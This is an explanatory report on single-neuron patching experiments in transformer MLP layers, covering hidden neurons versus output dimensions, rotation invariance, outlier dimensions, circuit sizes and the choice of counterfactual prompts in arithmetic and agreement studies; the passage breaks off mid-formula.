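# Intervening on single neurons in transformer MLP layers, and whether one neuron can carry a task-specific computation

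## Neurons, MLP layers and interventions on them

Single-neuron intervention is an experimental method for finding out which parts of a neural network contribute to its output. A researcher runs a trained network on an input, replaces the value of one neuron (a number the network computes along the way), lets the network continue from the new value, and measures how the output changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what neural networks do by studying how their internal parts work. In language models, researchers often apply it to the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which hold more than half of the parameters in many such models. They test thousands of neurons, rank them by the size of the change, and often conclude that the model carries out a task, such as adding two numbers, in the top-ranked neurons. How well the experiment supports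 that conclusion depends on what exactly the researcher replaced, what they replaced it with, and which other explanations the experiment rules out.

### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-J, an open model from 2021 often used in research on arithmetic, has about six billion parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to its model card, EleutherAI's *GPT-J 6B*. GPT-J converts each token into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of 28 blocks. Papers also call these blocks layers, so "layer 19" means a whole block and "the MLP layer of layer 19" means one part of it.

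Each block has two parts, attention and an MLP layer. Each part computes a vector from the running total at a token's position, called the residual stream, and adds the vector to that total. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any depth as the token's original vector plus the outputs of all the layers below. After the last block, a final matrix turns the stream at a position into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. When the text is a question, only the probabilities at the last position matter, because the answer comes next.

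An attention head takes information from the residual stream at one token and adds it to the stream at the same or a later token, while an MLP layer processes each position separately. In a prompt like "How much is 12 plus 5?", the operands are in the middle and the model predicts the answer at the end, so attention has to bring information about the operands to the last position before an MLP layer there can use it.

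Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, write one block of GPT-J as

h_new = h_old + a + m,

where h is the residual stream at one position, a the output of attention and m the output of the MLP layer. In GPT-J both parts start from h_old. In many other transformers the MLP layer comes second and starts from h_old + a.

### The MLP layer and its two kinds of unit

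Let x be the vector that the MLP layer receives from the residual stream at one position. Leaving out constant terms and a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the layer computes

m = W_out σ(W_in x).

The matrix W_in turns the 4,096 numbers of x into 16,384 numbers, and the nonlinearity σ acts on each separately. Stolfo and colleagues describe σ as a sigmoid, but the configuration in ModelCenter's *GPT-j* lists GELU, a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. Finally, W_out turns the 16,384 numbers back into 4,096, and the layer adds these to the residual stream. The model card confirms both widths, and Elhage and colleagues give the four-to-one ratio as typical. In GPT-J, the two matrices contain about 134 million parameters per block, or 3.76 billion over 28 blocks, which is about 62% of the model.

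The formula passes through two vectors, and an experimenter can intervene on either. An entry of σ(W_in x) is a hidden neuron. An entry of m is an output dimension. GPT-J has 458,752 hidden neurons and 114,688 output dimensions over its 28 blocks, and each of them takes a value at every token position. Call the value of hidden neuron i z_i, and the i-th column of W_out c_i. Then

m = z_1 c_1 + z_2 c_2 + … + z_16384 c_16384,

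so each hidden neuron has a fixed direction in which it pushes the residual stream, and its value sets how hard it pushes. Raising z_i by some amount d adds d times c_i to the stream, which in general alters all 4,096 coordinates at once. Raising an output dimension by d alters one coordinate and leaves the other 4,095 alone. That coordinate is already a sum of contributions from every hidden neuron in the layer, which is one reason why the two kinds of unit have a different standing as candidates for "the neuron that does the task".

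Many newer models, the LLaMA family among them, have a gated MLP layer with a third matrix:

m = W_out (σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_in x),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A hidden neuron is then an entry of the product in brackets, the last vector before W_out. The output dimensions are what they were before.

Papers use the word "neuron" for different units. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal work on neural networks, applies it to any single entry in the output vector of a layer or of one of its parts. Stolfo and colleagues likewise use it for the 4,096 output dimensions. Other authors use it only for the 16,384 hidden units. This report uses "unit" for both where the difference doesn't matter.

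### Why correlation is not enough, and how patching works

A unit's value can rise steadily with the correct sum over hundreds of addition prompts even if the model does not use that unit to add. A unit that responds only to the size of the first operand would show much the same pattern. If a researcher draws the two operands independently from the same range, the first operand alone correlates with the sum at about 0.71. Even a unit that tracks the sum perfectly may push the residual stream in a direction that no later layer responds to on these prompts, or other units may cancel its contribution.

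Probing is a common way of studying representations. A researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property, such as the number of a noun or the result of a sum, from the model's internal values. But a representation may contain this information by coincidence, while the model makes its predictions without it, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, mention that the probe may also learn the task itself. Given a vector that contains both operands of a sum, a sufficiently flexible probe can learn to add them, and its success then reflects its own training. Mueller and colleagues expect many false positives from searches that rely on probes. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic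 Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) criticizes a recent probing study of grammar for not checking whether the components it identified affect the model's behavior.

Patching is such a check, and it takes three runs of the same model. For example, the prompts "How much is 12 plus 5?" and "How much is 31 plus 5?" have the answers 17 and 36. They differ only in the first operand, and GPT-J has a single token for each of these numbers, so the two prompts match position by position. The test targets one hidden neuron in layer 19, at the last position.

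In the original run, the model processes the first prompt, and the researcher records the probabilities of 17 and 36. In the counterfactual run, the model processes the second prompt, and the researcher stores the chosen neuron's value. In the patched run, the model processes the first prompt again, but the researcher replaces the neuron's value with the stored one. If the neuron's value is, say, 0.4 on the first prompt and 2.1 on the second, the patch adds 1.7 times the neuron's column of W_out to the residual stream. The model's earlier computations and the layer's other 16,383 hidden neurons stay the same as in the original run. Later layers at the last position receive the altered stream, so their outputs may change. If the probability of 17 then falls and that of 36 rises, the change must have come through this neuron, because the researcher altered nothing else. The size of the change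 is the neuron's indirect effect, which can be calculated with any of several formulas.

The effect of a patch depends on the token position as well as the unit. At the last position, a patch in layer 19 can affect the next-token prediction only through the layers above it at that same position. A patch at the token "12" can affect the prediction only if attention carries its effects to the last position. Vig and colleagues, who studied gender bias, patched at the word for a profession in the middle of the prompt.

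A result from one pair of prompts may not hold for others, so experimenters average over many pairs. They also make sure beforehand that the model can do the task, because there is little point in looking for the neurons behind an addition that the model gets wrong. Stolfo and colleagues, for instance, put two solved examples of the same operation before each question.

### Where the method comes from

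Patching adapts mediation analysis, a statistical technique that separates the part of a treatment's effect that runs through an intermediate variable from the part that does not. Robins and Greenland formalised this division in 1992, and Pearl later relabelled its parts "natural" direct and indirect effects, as *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) recounts. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin, which in turn affects the disease. To isolate the effect that runs through aspirin, a doctor would withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken under treatment. This is hardly ever possible, because it requires seeing the same person both treated and untreated. A language model can be run again with a different input, an advantage that Vig and colleagues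 stressed when they brought the method to language models in 2020. They changed "The nurse said that" to "The man said that", which in their example raised the probability of "he" from 3.1% to 31.5% and lowered that of "she" from 22.4% to 2.4%. They then patched single neurons to measure how much of this change each one could transmit. Finlayson and colleagues applied the procedure to subject-verb agreement in 2021, with changes such as "author" to "authors". Stolfo and colleagues applied it to arithmetic in 2023. They judged it impractical to test every neuron in a model with billions of parameters, so they first patched the whole output of each MLP layer and each attention part, then tested neurons only in layer 19. All three groups patched entries of vectors as wide as the residual stream, so none of them tested the more numerous hidden neurons.

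### Four claims about a unit

When a researcher patches a unit, sees the model's answer change, and says the unit is "involved in addition", the claim can have several meanings. Four are common, and each requires different evidence.

The weakest of these is influence, which means that changing the unit changes the answer. Any replacement value can be used to test for it, including zero or the unit's average over many texts, which is called ablation. This test is easy to pass, because a large enough change to a hidden neuron makes its column of W_out outweigh everything else in the residual stream and disturbs almost any prediction. The unit also doesn't need to have anything to do with the particular sum. Suppose a neuron takes the same high value on every addition prompt and raises the probability that some number comes next. Ablating it would do damage, but patching it from one sum to another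 would have no effect, since the stored value and the original value are equal.

Mediation means that the unit carries part of the difference between two inputs. The unit's value must differ between the two prompts, and the later computation must respond to that difference. Patching tests both conditions together, but it does not show which difference the unit carries. For example, "12 plus 5" and "31 plus 5" differ in the first operand, the sum, the last digit of the sum and whether the sum is odd, and a unit that relays any of these could produce the effect. A null result does not rule out mediation, because other units may hold the same information and compensate for the change. Mueller and colleagues report such compensation among attention heads after ablation.

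A neuron is specific to a task if it mediates the model's answers on that task and not on others. A neuron that favours large numbers over small ones would mediate the answer to a sum, but also to "Paul has 3 apples and 12 pens. How many pens does Paul have?", which requires no addition. Only patching on the second task would show that the neuron is not specific to addition. Stolfo and colleagues made comparisons of this sort, using number retrieval and factual questions. Specificity is always relative to the tasks tested, and Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in the journal version of *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, observe that studies seldom measure selectivity and tend to assume that it follows from other virtues of an explanation.

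The last claim is that the neuron computes an identifiable step of the task. In an addition task, for example, it might compute the carry, taking a high value when the last digits of the operands sum to ten or more. This claim is useful because it can be wrong in ways that the other claims cannot. If the neuron signals a carry and later layers use it as one, then setting it to its high value on "12 plus 5", where nothing carries, should push the model's answer from 17 towards 27 rather than towards an arbitrary number. The researcher should also be able to predict which new prompts will activate the neuron. A large indirect effect does not show that the neuron computes the step, because it may only pass on a result that other units have computed. Mueller and colleagues say that finding influential components is not sufficient for understanding a mechanism.

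Showing that a neuron performs a particular function does not establish that it is specific to one task, although function is the stronger claim in most respects. For example, a neuron that computes the carry in addition might work equally well when the model adds hours or prices, so it would not be specific to either kind of question. The claim that a single neuron carries a task-specific computation requires evidence of both function and specificity, and a definition of how broad the task is.

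## Choosing between output dimensions and hidden neurons

Before testing any of these claims, a researcher has to choose between hidden neurons and output dimensions, and this choice can greatly affect the results. On one grammatical task, it changed the number of units needed to reproduce a model's behaviour by a factor of about a hundred.

### What each patch adds to the residual stream

Take one MLP layer at one token position. Let Δz_j be the value of hidden neuron j on the counterfactual prompt minus its value on the original prompt. Patching this neuron changes the layer's output from m to

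m + Δz_j c_j,

where c_j is the neuron's column of W_out. Let Δm_k be the same difference for output dimension k. Patching that dimension changes the layer's output to

m + Δm_k e_k,

where e_k is a vector with a 1 in place k and zeros everywhere else. If c_jk is the k-th entry of column c_j, then

Δm_k = c_1k Δz_1 + c_2k Δz_2 + … = Σ_j c_jk Δz_j.

Patching all the hidden neurons of the layer together has exactly the same result as patching all its output dimensions together, since either way m takes its counterfactual value. The effects of the separate patches also have the same sum, but only approximately. Let F be the measure of the model's answer, for instance the logit difference, which is the raw score of one answer minus the raw score of a competing one. Let g_k be the rate at which F changes when coordinate k of m increases slightly. For small changes, the effect of a patch is the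 dot product of g with the vector that the patch adds. This gives (g · c_j) Δz_j for hidden neuron j and g_k Δm_k for output dimension k. Summing over all output dimensions and inserting the formula for Δm_k gives

Σ_k g_k Δm_k = Σ_k g_k Σ_j c_jk Δz_j = Σ_j (g · c_j) Δz_j.

To first order, a sweep over output dimensions and a sweep over hidden neurons divide the same total in two different ways. A layer with two hidden neurons and two output dimensions shows how different the divisions can be. Suppose the columns are c_1 = (3, 1) and c_2 = (−3, 1), both neurons rise by 1 between the prompts, and g = (1, 1). Each inner cell of the table holds one product g_k c_jk Δz_j.

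| | Output dimension 1 | Output dimension 2 | Effect of patching the hidden neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neuron 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Hidden neuron 2 | −3 | 1 | −2 |
| Effect of patching the output dimension | 0 | 2 | 2 (total) |

The sweep over hidden neurons shows that one neuron moves the output strongly towards the counterfactual answer and another moves it away. The sweep over output dimensions shows no effect in the first dimension, because the two neurons' contributions cancel before the researcher patches anything. Cancellation can also hide a hidden neuron's effect, if some entries of its column raise F and others lower it. In the table, hidden neuron 1 accounts for 200% of the total, so it is risky to read an effect as a share of what the layer does.

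### Why rotation matters for one kind of unit and not the other

Both divisions are equally valid algebraically, but the architecture gives a reason to prefer one. A basis is a choice of coordinate axes for a vector. Researchers call a basis privileged if the architecture treats its axes differently from rotated ones. Training is then more likely to align meaningful quantities with single coordinates.

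The hidden neurons have a privileged basis because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45° first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Rotating the hidden axes therefore changes what the network computes. One can reorder the neurons, or in a gated layer double a neuron's row of W_in and halve its column of W_out, but these changes preserve the product Δz_j c_j and so don't change the effect of a patch.

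No nonlinearity acts on the separate coordinates of the residual stream. Every matrix that reads from the stream first mixes all the coordinates together. Suppose someone rotates the stream by a matrix Q, so that x becomes Qx. They then replace W_in by W_in Qᵀ, where Qᵀ undoes the rotation, and W_out by Q W_out. The layer now computes

Q W_out σ(W_in Qᵀ Q x) = Q W_out σ(W_in x),

which is its old output in the new coordinates. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, Q cancels before the nonlinearity, so the two never interfere. The rest of the network has to follow suit: according to *ARO* (2026), the embeddings, all the layers and the final output matrix must share the same rotation. The model then gives the same output for every possible input. Ashkboos and colleagues, in *SliceGPT*, introduced this property under the name "computational invariance"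 and used it to remove up to a quarter of the parameters of large models with little loss of accuracy.

Such a rotation can change how many neurons a sweep over output dimensions finds. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates and only one hidden neuron contributes to the MLP layer's change, with column c = (1, 0) and Δz = 1. The layer's change is then Δm = (1, 0). Later layers respond only to the first coordinate, with g = (2, 0). Patching output dimension 1 has an effect of 2 and patching output dimension 2 has none, so a researcher would report a single neuron. Now rotate the stream by 45° and adjust the other weights to match. The change becomes Δm = (0.71, 0.71) and the rates become g = (1.41, 1.41), so each output dimension has an effect of 1. The researcher would now report two equally important neurons, although the model behaves as before. The hidden neuron's effect is g ·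 c = 2 in both versions.

Rotating the stream can also concentrate a layer's effect in a single output dimension. For any one pair of prompts, a rotation could align Δm with the first axis. Patching output dimension 1 would then have the full effect of patching the layer, and patching the other 4,095 dimensions of a model like GPT-J would have no effect. With many pairs, this works only to the extent that their changes point in the same direction. Still, two models that agree on every input can differ in which output dimension carries a task, so a finding about an output dimension depends partly on the basis in which the weights are written. This bears on the arithmetic study by Stolfo and colleagues, whose ranked neurons are all output dimensions.

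### Evidence that output coordinates are not arbitrary

Trained models do not come with random coordinates, however, and there are reasons to think that some output dimensions are special after all.

One possible reason is normalisation. Before a layer reads the residual stream, the model rescales the stream's vector to a standard length and usually multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number, called a gain. Unequal gains treat the coordinates differently. The original form of layer normalisation, which GPT-J uses, also subtracts the average of all the coordinates. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that this subtraction is compatible only with rotations that keep the direction (1, 1, …, 1) on its own line. Neither operation matters much if the question is what function the model computes, because both can be absorbed into neighbouring weight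 matrices. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running models with low-precision numbers, does this with the gains, and SliceGPT does it with the subtraction. Changes to the weights can then exactly offset any rotation of the stream.

The stronger evidence comes from outlier dimensions, a small number of coordinates in the residual stream that take extreme values. Tim Dettmers had reported coordinates up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. In their 200-million-parameter model, whose residual stream had 1,280 coordinates, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that exceeded 6 in absolute value at some point. They also measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few values are extreme. If the model stored its features in random directions, the coordinates of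 each token's vector would be roughly normally distributed, with a kurtosis of about 3. The actual kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the vectors at random, so the extreme values lined up with the axes.

Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes. They trained a model whose normalisation used one gain for all coordinates and did not subtract the mean, and the outliers were at least as extreme as before. To test whether rounding errors play a part, they rotated the weights of a finished model, and its loss barely changed. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the ordinary one, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was close to 3. When all the layers shared one rotation, the extreme values reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers computed.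 When every layer had its own rotation, the extreme values nearly vanished. Transformers evidently don't need special coordinates to work well, but something in ordinary training produces them. Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, because it scales each weight's update by that weight's gradient history and so depends on the axes, but they did not claim to have proved this.

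In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent, whose updates do not depend on the choice of axes. With Adam, the kurtosis ended more than 100 above the normal value. With gradient descent, it stayed at the normal value throughout, although training needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The contrast is clear, but the model is tiny by current standards. In *From Attention to Activation* (2024), an altered Adam that keeps its statistics in a rotated basis largely removed the outliers, which is consistent with this result.

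The evidence is harder to interpret at larger scale. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens without producing outliers. They replaced Adam with an optimiser called Muon, but they also changed the normalisation and the embeddings, so we can't tell how much Muon contributed. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) describes models that have much smaller activations but still use Adam and differ only in architecture. The optimiser is therefore probably not the only cause of large activations, though smaller activations do not by themselves show that the axes are no longer special.

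Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) argue in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* that the special coordinates carry information about a task in some models. They fine-tuned eight models on five classification tasks, then tried to classify sentences using only the highest-variance coordinate of the final sentence vector, based on whether it was above or below a threshold. On a sentiment task, GPT-2 scored 91.77% with the full vector and 91.69% with that one coordinate. Averaged over the five tasks, using one coordinate lowered the score by a relative 2.85% for GPT-2 and 16.33% for BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions.

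This result is weaker evidence for a task-specific neuron than it looks. A threshold on a coordinate is a very simple probe, not a patch, and the models had extra training on the task. The coordinates were also hardly specific to the task. GPT-2's three largest outlier dimensions were the same before and after the extra training, and some of its dimensions were outliers on every task and with every random seed. Rudman and colleagues conclude that some models adapt the same small set of dimensions to different tasks.

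Causal evidence also raises the same doubt. *BERT Busters* (2021) reports that disabling a few outlier dimensions, which altered less than 0.0001% of the model's parameters, badly damaged BERT's performance. It also reports outlier dimensions in GPT-2 and other models, where the damage varied. Normalisation could explain such general damage. If one coordinate makes up much of the vector's length, changing it changes the number by which the model divides all the other coordinates.

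In a sweep over output dimensions, a coordinate can rank first simply because its value varies so much between prompts, which makes Δm_k large. One check is to repeat the sweep along randomly rotated axes of the same vector. If the best rotated axis does about as well as the best original one, there is no reason to treat the original coordinate as a natural unit. If the original does much better, it is special in some way, but the researcher still has to test whether it affects unrelated tasks just as much.

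### Measuring how many units a task needs

A researcher who finds neither neurons nor output dimensions satisfactory can train a new set of units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite a vector from the model as a sum of a few directions out of a large collection:

m = f_1 v_1 + f_2 v_2 + … + b + ε.

The directions v_i are called features, the weights f_i are mostly zero, b is a constant vector, and ε is the SAE's reconstruction error. Patching a feature adds Δf_i v_i to the stream, much as patching a hidden neuron adds Δz_j c_j, but W_out is part of the model, while the SAE is an approximation trained afterwards. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with 64 times as many features as the vector has entries, and ε still accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance.

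They tested features and neurons on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model. A circuit, for this purpose, is a chosen set of units C, and two scores assess it. Let F(M) be the average of the measure for the intact model M and F(∅) its average when the researcher replaces every unit under study with that unit's mean over the data. F(C) is the average when only the units outside C get their mean values, and F(M∖C) the average when only the units inside C do. Then

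faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)),

completeness = (F(M∖C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)).

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the intact model and 0.5 with everything ablated. If it is 3.3 with only the circuit working, faithfulness is 2.8/3.5 = 0.8. If it is 1.2 with only the circuit ablated, completeness is 0.7/3.5 = 0.2, so the units outside the circuit recover a fifth of the 3.5 gap without it. A set of units can score well on faithfulness and badly on completeness when other units perform the same computation.

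Because the replacement values are means over the data, this method misses any neuron that has the same value on every sentence, as patching does. The scores therefore cover only the units that distinguish one sentence from another, not everything the model needs to produce a verb.

Marks and colleagues recovered most of the model's performance with fewer than 100 feature nodes, but needed around 1,500 neurons to recover half of it. Human raters also found the features easier to interpret. However, Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any coordinate of the vectors they examined, whether or not a nonlinearity comes just before it. Those vectors were the outputs of attention and MLP layers and the residual stream. They did not include the hidden neurons, so the results don't show how hidden neurons compare with features. The comparison also favours features in one respect, because it counts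 an SAE's whole error vector as a single node, which Marks and colleagues warn is not fairly comparable to a neuron.

### Subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with hidden neurons included, using the same benchmark on a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark has four kinds of unfinished sentence, from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like", each paired with a counterfactual that switches the subject between singular and plural. The researchers measured the logit difference between the two forms of the verb, such as "are" and "is". For each kind, they took 300 pairs of sentences, gave every unit an attribution score (a gradient-based estimate of its indirect effect), and put the highest-scoring units into the circuit. They then measured faithfulness and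 completeness with real ablations on 40 held-out pairs, so errors in the attribution estimates could lead to a poor choice of units but could not inflate the final scores.

Circuits made of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of similar quality made of the MLP layers' output dimensions, even though there are more hidden neurons to choose from. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 hidden neurons and 131,072 output dimensions. The difference in circuit size was roughly the same in Gemma 2 2B, and circuits in Gemma 2 9B also needed far fewer hidden neurons than output dimensions.

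The formulas for the two patches suggest why. Leaving a hidden neuron unablated preserves its whole column. Preserving the same column through output dimensions would require keeping nearly all 4,096 of them, because a typical column has nonzero entries throughout. Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the difference comes from the privileged basis of the hidden neurons. They also found that the scores of hidden neurons were more spread out, with more extreme values, so a few neurons together had a large effect. The top output dimensions clustered in the last two layers, while the top hidden neurons came from many depths of the model. A sweep over output dimensions could therefore mislead a researcher about where the computation happens and how many units share it.

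SAE features still had a small advantage over hidden neurons when Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients, the scoring method of the earlier study. That advantage disappeared when they switched to RelP, a more accurate method, and about 200 hidden neurons were then enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP also helped output dimensions, but it probably would not have changed the result of the earlier comparison. *RelP* (2025) applied the method to Pythia-70M, following the set-up of Marks and colleagues, and still had to ablate hundreds of neurons for an effect that a few features could produce.

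Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two tokens as two nodes, so the 200-node circuit may contain fewer than 200 distinct neurons, at most 0.04% of the total. The ablations affect only the kind of unit under test, so attention keeps running when hidden neurons are ablated, and the neurons in the circuit are not a complete mechanism for agreement. The held-out sentences follow the same templates as the others, so the result provides little evidence about agreement in ordinary prose. Hidden neurons kept their advantage over output dimensions when the researchers chose the circuit without counterfactual sentences.

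Hidden neurons are a far better place than output dimensions to look for a single neuron that carries a computation, and on this benchmark they do as well as features that take a lot of compute to train. But even a choice between "is" and "are" takes about 200 hidden neurons. In a separate case study on state capitals, though, Arora and colleagues could often change the answer by rescaling just one.

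### At which token to patch

A researcher must choose both a unit and the token at which to patch it. In "The secretaries near the cars", the verb has to agree with "secretaries", but the model predicts the verb at "cars". Arora and colleagues found that the units with the highest attribution scores at "secretaries" were mostly neurons in the middle layers, several of which respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. At "cars", they were mostly neurons in the last layers that relate to the form of the coming verb. Neuron 11,158 of layer 30 scored highest there, at 0.516. Neuron 12,056 of layer 19 scored 0.151 at "secretaries", 0.037 at "near" and 0.091 at "cars".

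Testing only the last token would have missed the layer 19 neuron's largest effect and ranked the layer 30 neuron far above it. That ranking would be correct for the last token, but it favours units that act on the answer once the model has nearly determined it. Similarly, in an addition prompt, a sweep at the last token cannot find neurons that process an operand at that operand's position.

When all prompts follow one template, it makes sense to average each unit's effect separately at each token position, as Marks and colleagues did for agreement. For varied text, where the fifth word plays a different role in each sentence, they summed each unit's effects over all tokens before averaging. With this sum, a neuron that raises the right answer's score at one token and lowers it by the same amount at another will seem to have no effect. Patching the neuron at every token in a single run can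 give a different result from the sum, because the change at an early token can alter how later layers respond to the change at a later one.

It is best to choose the position before running the sweep, based on what the neuron is supposed to do. Testing every position of a six-token prompt in Llama 3.1 8B would mean ranking about 2.75 million values, and the top score that chance alone can produce rises with the number of values ranked.

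## Choosing the counterfactual input and the measure of effect

Even for a fixed unit and token, a patch's result depends on the second prompt. A sweep can find only units whose values differ between the two prompts. The result of a patch also depends on the measure, because a patch can change the model's output considerably without changing the two answers the researcher compares.

### What a pair of prompts can find

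A capable model completes the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, pair this prompt with different second prompts. Patching with "The Louvre is in" finds the parts of the model that deal with the landmark and its location, while patching with an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt finds the parts that register the language. A component that responds to any statement about a place has the same value on the Colosseum and Louvre prompts, so patching between them cannot find it.

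Stolfo and colleagues used three kinds of pair to study arithmetic in GPT-J.

| Kind of pair | Example | Stays the same | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different operands | 12 plus 5, 31 plus 8 | Operator | Operands and result |
| Different operands, same result | 25 plus 7, 14 plus 18 | Operator and result | Operands |
| Different operator | 11 plus 7, 11 times 7 | Operands | Operator and result |

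Their main experiment used pairs of prompts with different operands, 50 pairs for each of six wordings of each of the four basic operations. Patching whole layers had large effects at the operands in the first MLP layer, and at the last token in the attention parts of layers 11–18 and the MLP layers around layer 20. We cannot tell from these pairs whether a layer carries the operands or the result, since both change.

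Prompt pairs with the same result help to distinguish units that carry the result from units that carry an operand. A unit that carries only the sum has the same value on "25 plus 7" and "14 plus 18", so patching it does nothing, while a unit that carries an operand can still have an effect. Stolfo and colleagues summed the effects of all MLP layers at all tokens, on a logarithmic scale, and calculated how much of the total came from the upper half of the model at the last token. This share was 40.2% when the results differed and 4.4% when they were the same. With equal results, the effects at the operands remained, the effects of attention changed little, and the largest MLP effects at the last token moved from layers 19–20 to layers 14–18. They concluded that the MLP layers around layer 20 add information about the result to the residual stream.

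They also counted how often a patch changed the model's answer in the same-result pairs. Patches in layers 14–17 were more likely to turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and patches in layers 19–20 were more likely to turn a wrong answer into the correct one. This fits their conclusion. Both prompts in a pair have the same correct answer, so patching a layer that carries the result can bring in a correct result from the other prompt.

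When the operator changed and the operands stayed the same, the late MLP layers had a share of 31.4%. This share is harder to interpret because changing the operator usually changes the result too. For example, 11 + 7 is 18 and 11 × 7 is 77. A unit that carries the result would therefore respond even if it held no information about the operator. Only unusual pairs, such as 2 + 2 and 2 × 2, or 7 × 1 and 7 ÷ 1, change the operator while keeping the operands and the result the same.

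Changing both operands at once can also hide part of a neuron's effect. Suppose a neuron carries only the first operand, and a researcher patches its value from "31 plus 8" into "12 plus 5". If later layers use that value, the model's output should move towards 31 + 5 = 36, which is the answer to neither prompt. A measure that compares only the two prompts' answers, 17 and 39, will include the fall in 17 but not the rise in 36. If the patched value comes from "31 plus 5" instead, 36 is that prompt's answer, so the measure includes both changes.

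Testing a claim about one step of the calculation requires even narrower pairs. Going from 14 + 15 to 14 + 16 raises the second operand and the sum by one and introduces a carry. Going from 14 + 14 to 14 + 15 makes the same two changes without a carry. If a neuron has a large effect in the first pair and hardly any in the second, it probably responds to the carry or to the tens digit of the sum, which the carry always changes. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow variations like these for exploring a model, and wide ones for confirming that a proposed set of components is complete.

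The model also has to answer both prompts correctly. GPT-J correctly answered 67.8% of the questions in the study by Stolfo and colleagues. If it gets the counterfactual question wrong, the stored value may carry a wrong result, and a measure based on the right result will underestimate the unit's effect. Zhang and Nanda (2023) discarded prompts that GPT-J got wrong when they repeated the arithmetic experiment in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

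### Replacing words or adding noise

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of altering a prompt. The first replaces a word with a similar one, such as "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum". The second keeps the words but adds random noise to their embeddings, the vectors that initially represent them in the model. The noise was three times as large as the standard deviation of the embeddings. Adding noise does not require a second sentence with the same number of tokens, but it disturbs everything the embedding represents, so the researcher cannot choose which property to vary. A noised prompt also has no correct answer of its own to compare with the original prompt's.

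The two methods often gave different results, and neither always gave the sharper peak. For factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the MLP layers around layer 16, two to five times as high as with word replacement. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, replacement gave the sharper peak, by a factor of up to four, and for multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. In a third task, GPT-2 small had to continue sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. The two methods picked out mostly different attention heads, and the heads found by replacement better matched those from earlier studies.

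Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that it never reaches on real text. They tested sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with "Mary". Earlier work had identified three attention heads, called name movers, that copy the right name to the output. On normal prompts, these heads gave the right name 0.58 of their attention on average. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads showed the same pattern, now favoring "John". When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads split their attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers recovered the full difference between the names after replacement, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and it concerns attention heads,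 not neurons. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the amount of noise also matters, because with slightly less of it the model may still find the right answer.

Which word the researcher replaces can matter as much as the method. Zhang and Nanda found only one of the three name movers when they replaced the second "John", but found all three when they instead replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with unrelated names. They recommend word replacement where suitable words exist, and trying different words if several in the prompt matter.

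### Noising and denoising

Let a be the original prompt and a′ the altered one, and let M(a) and M(a′) be the unit's values on them. Y(a) is the measure when the model processes a normally. Y(a, M(a′)) is the measure when it processes a with the unit set to its value on a′. The researcher defines Y so that it is higher when the model favours the answer to a. Patching can then go in two directions:

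noising effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)),

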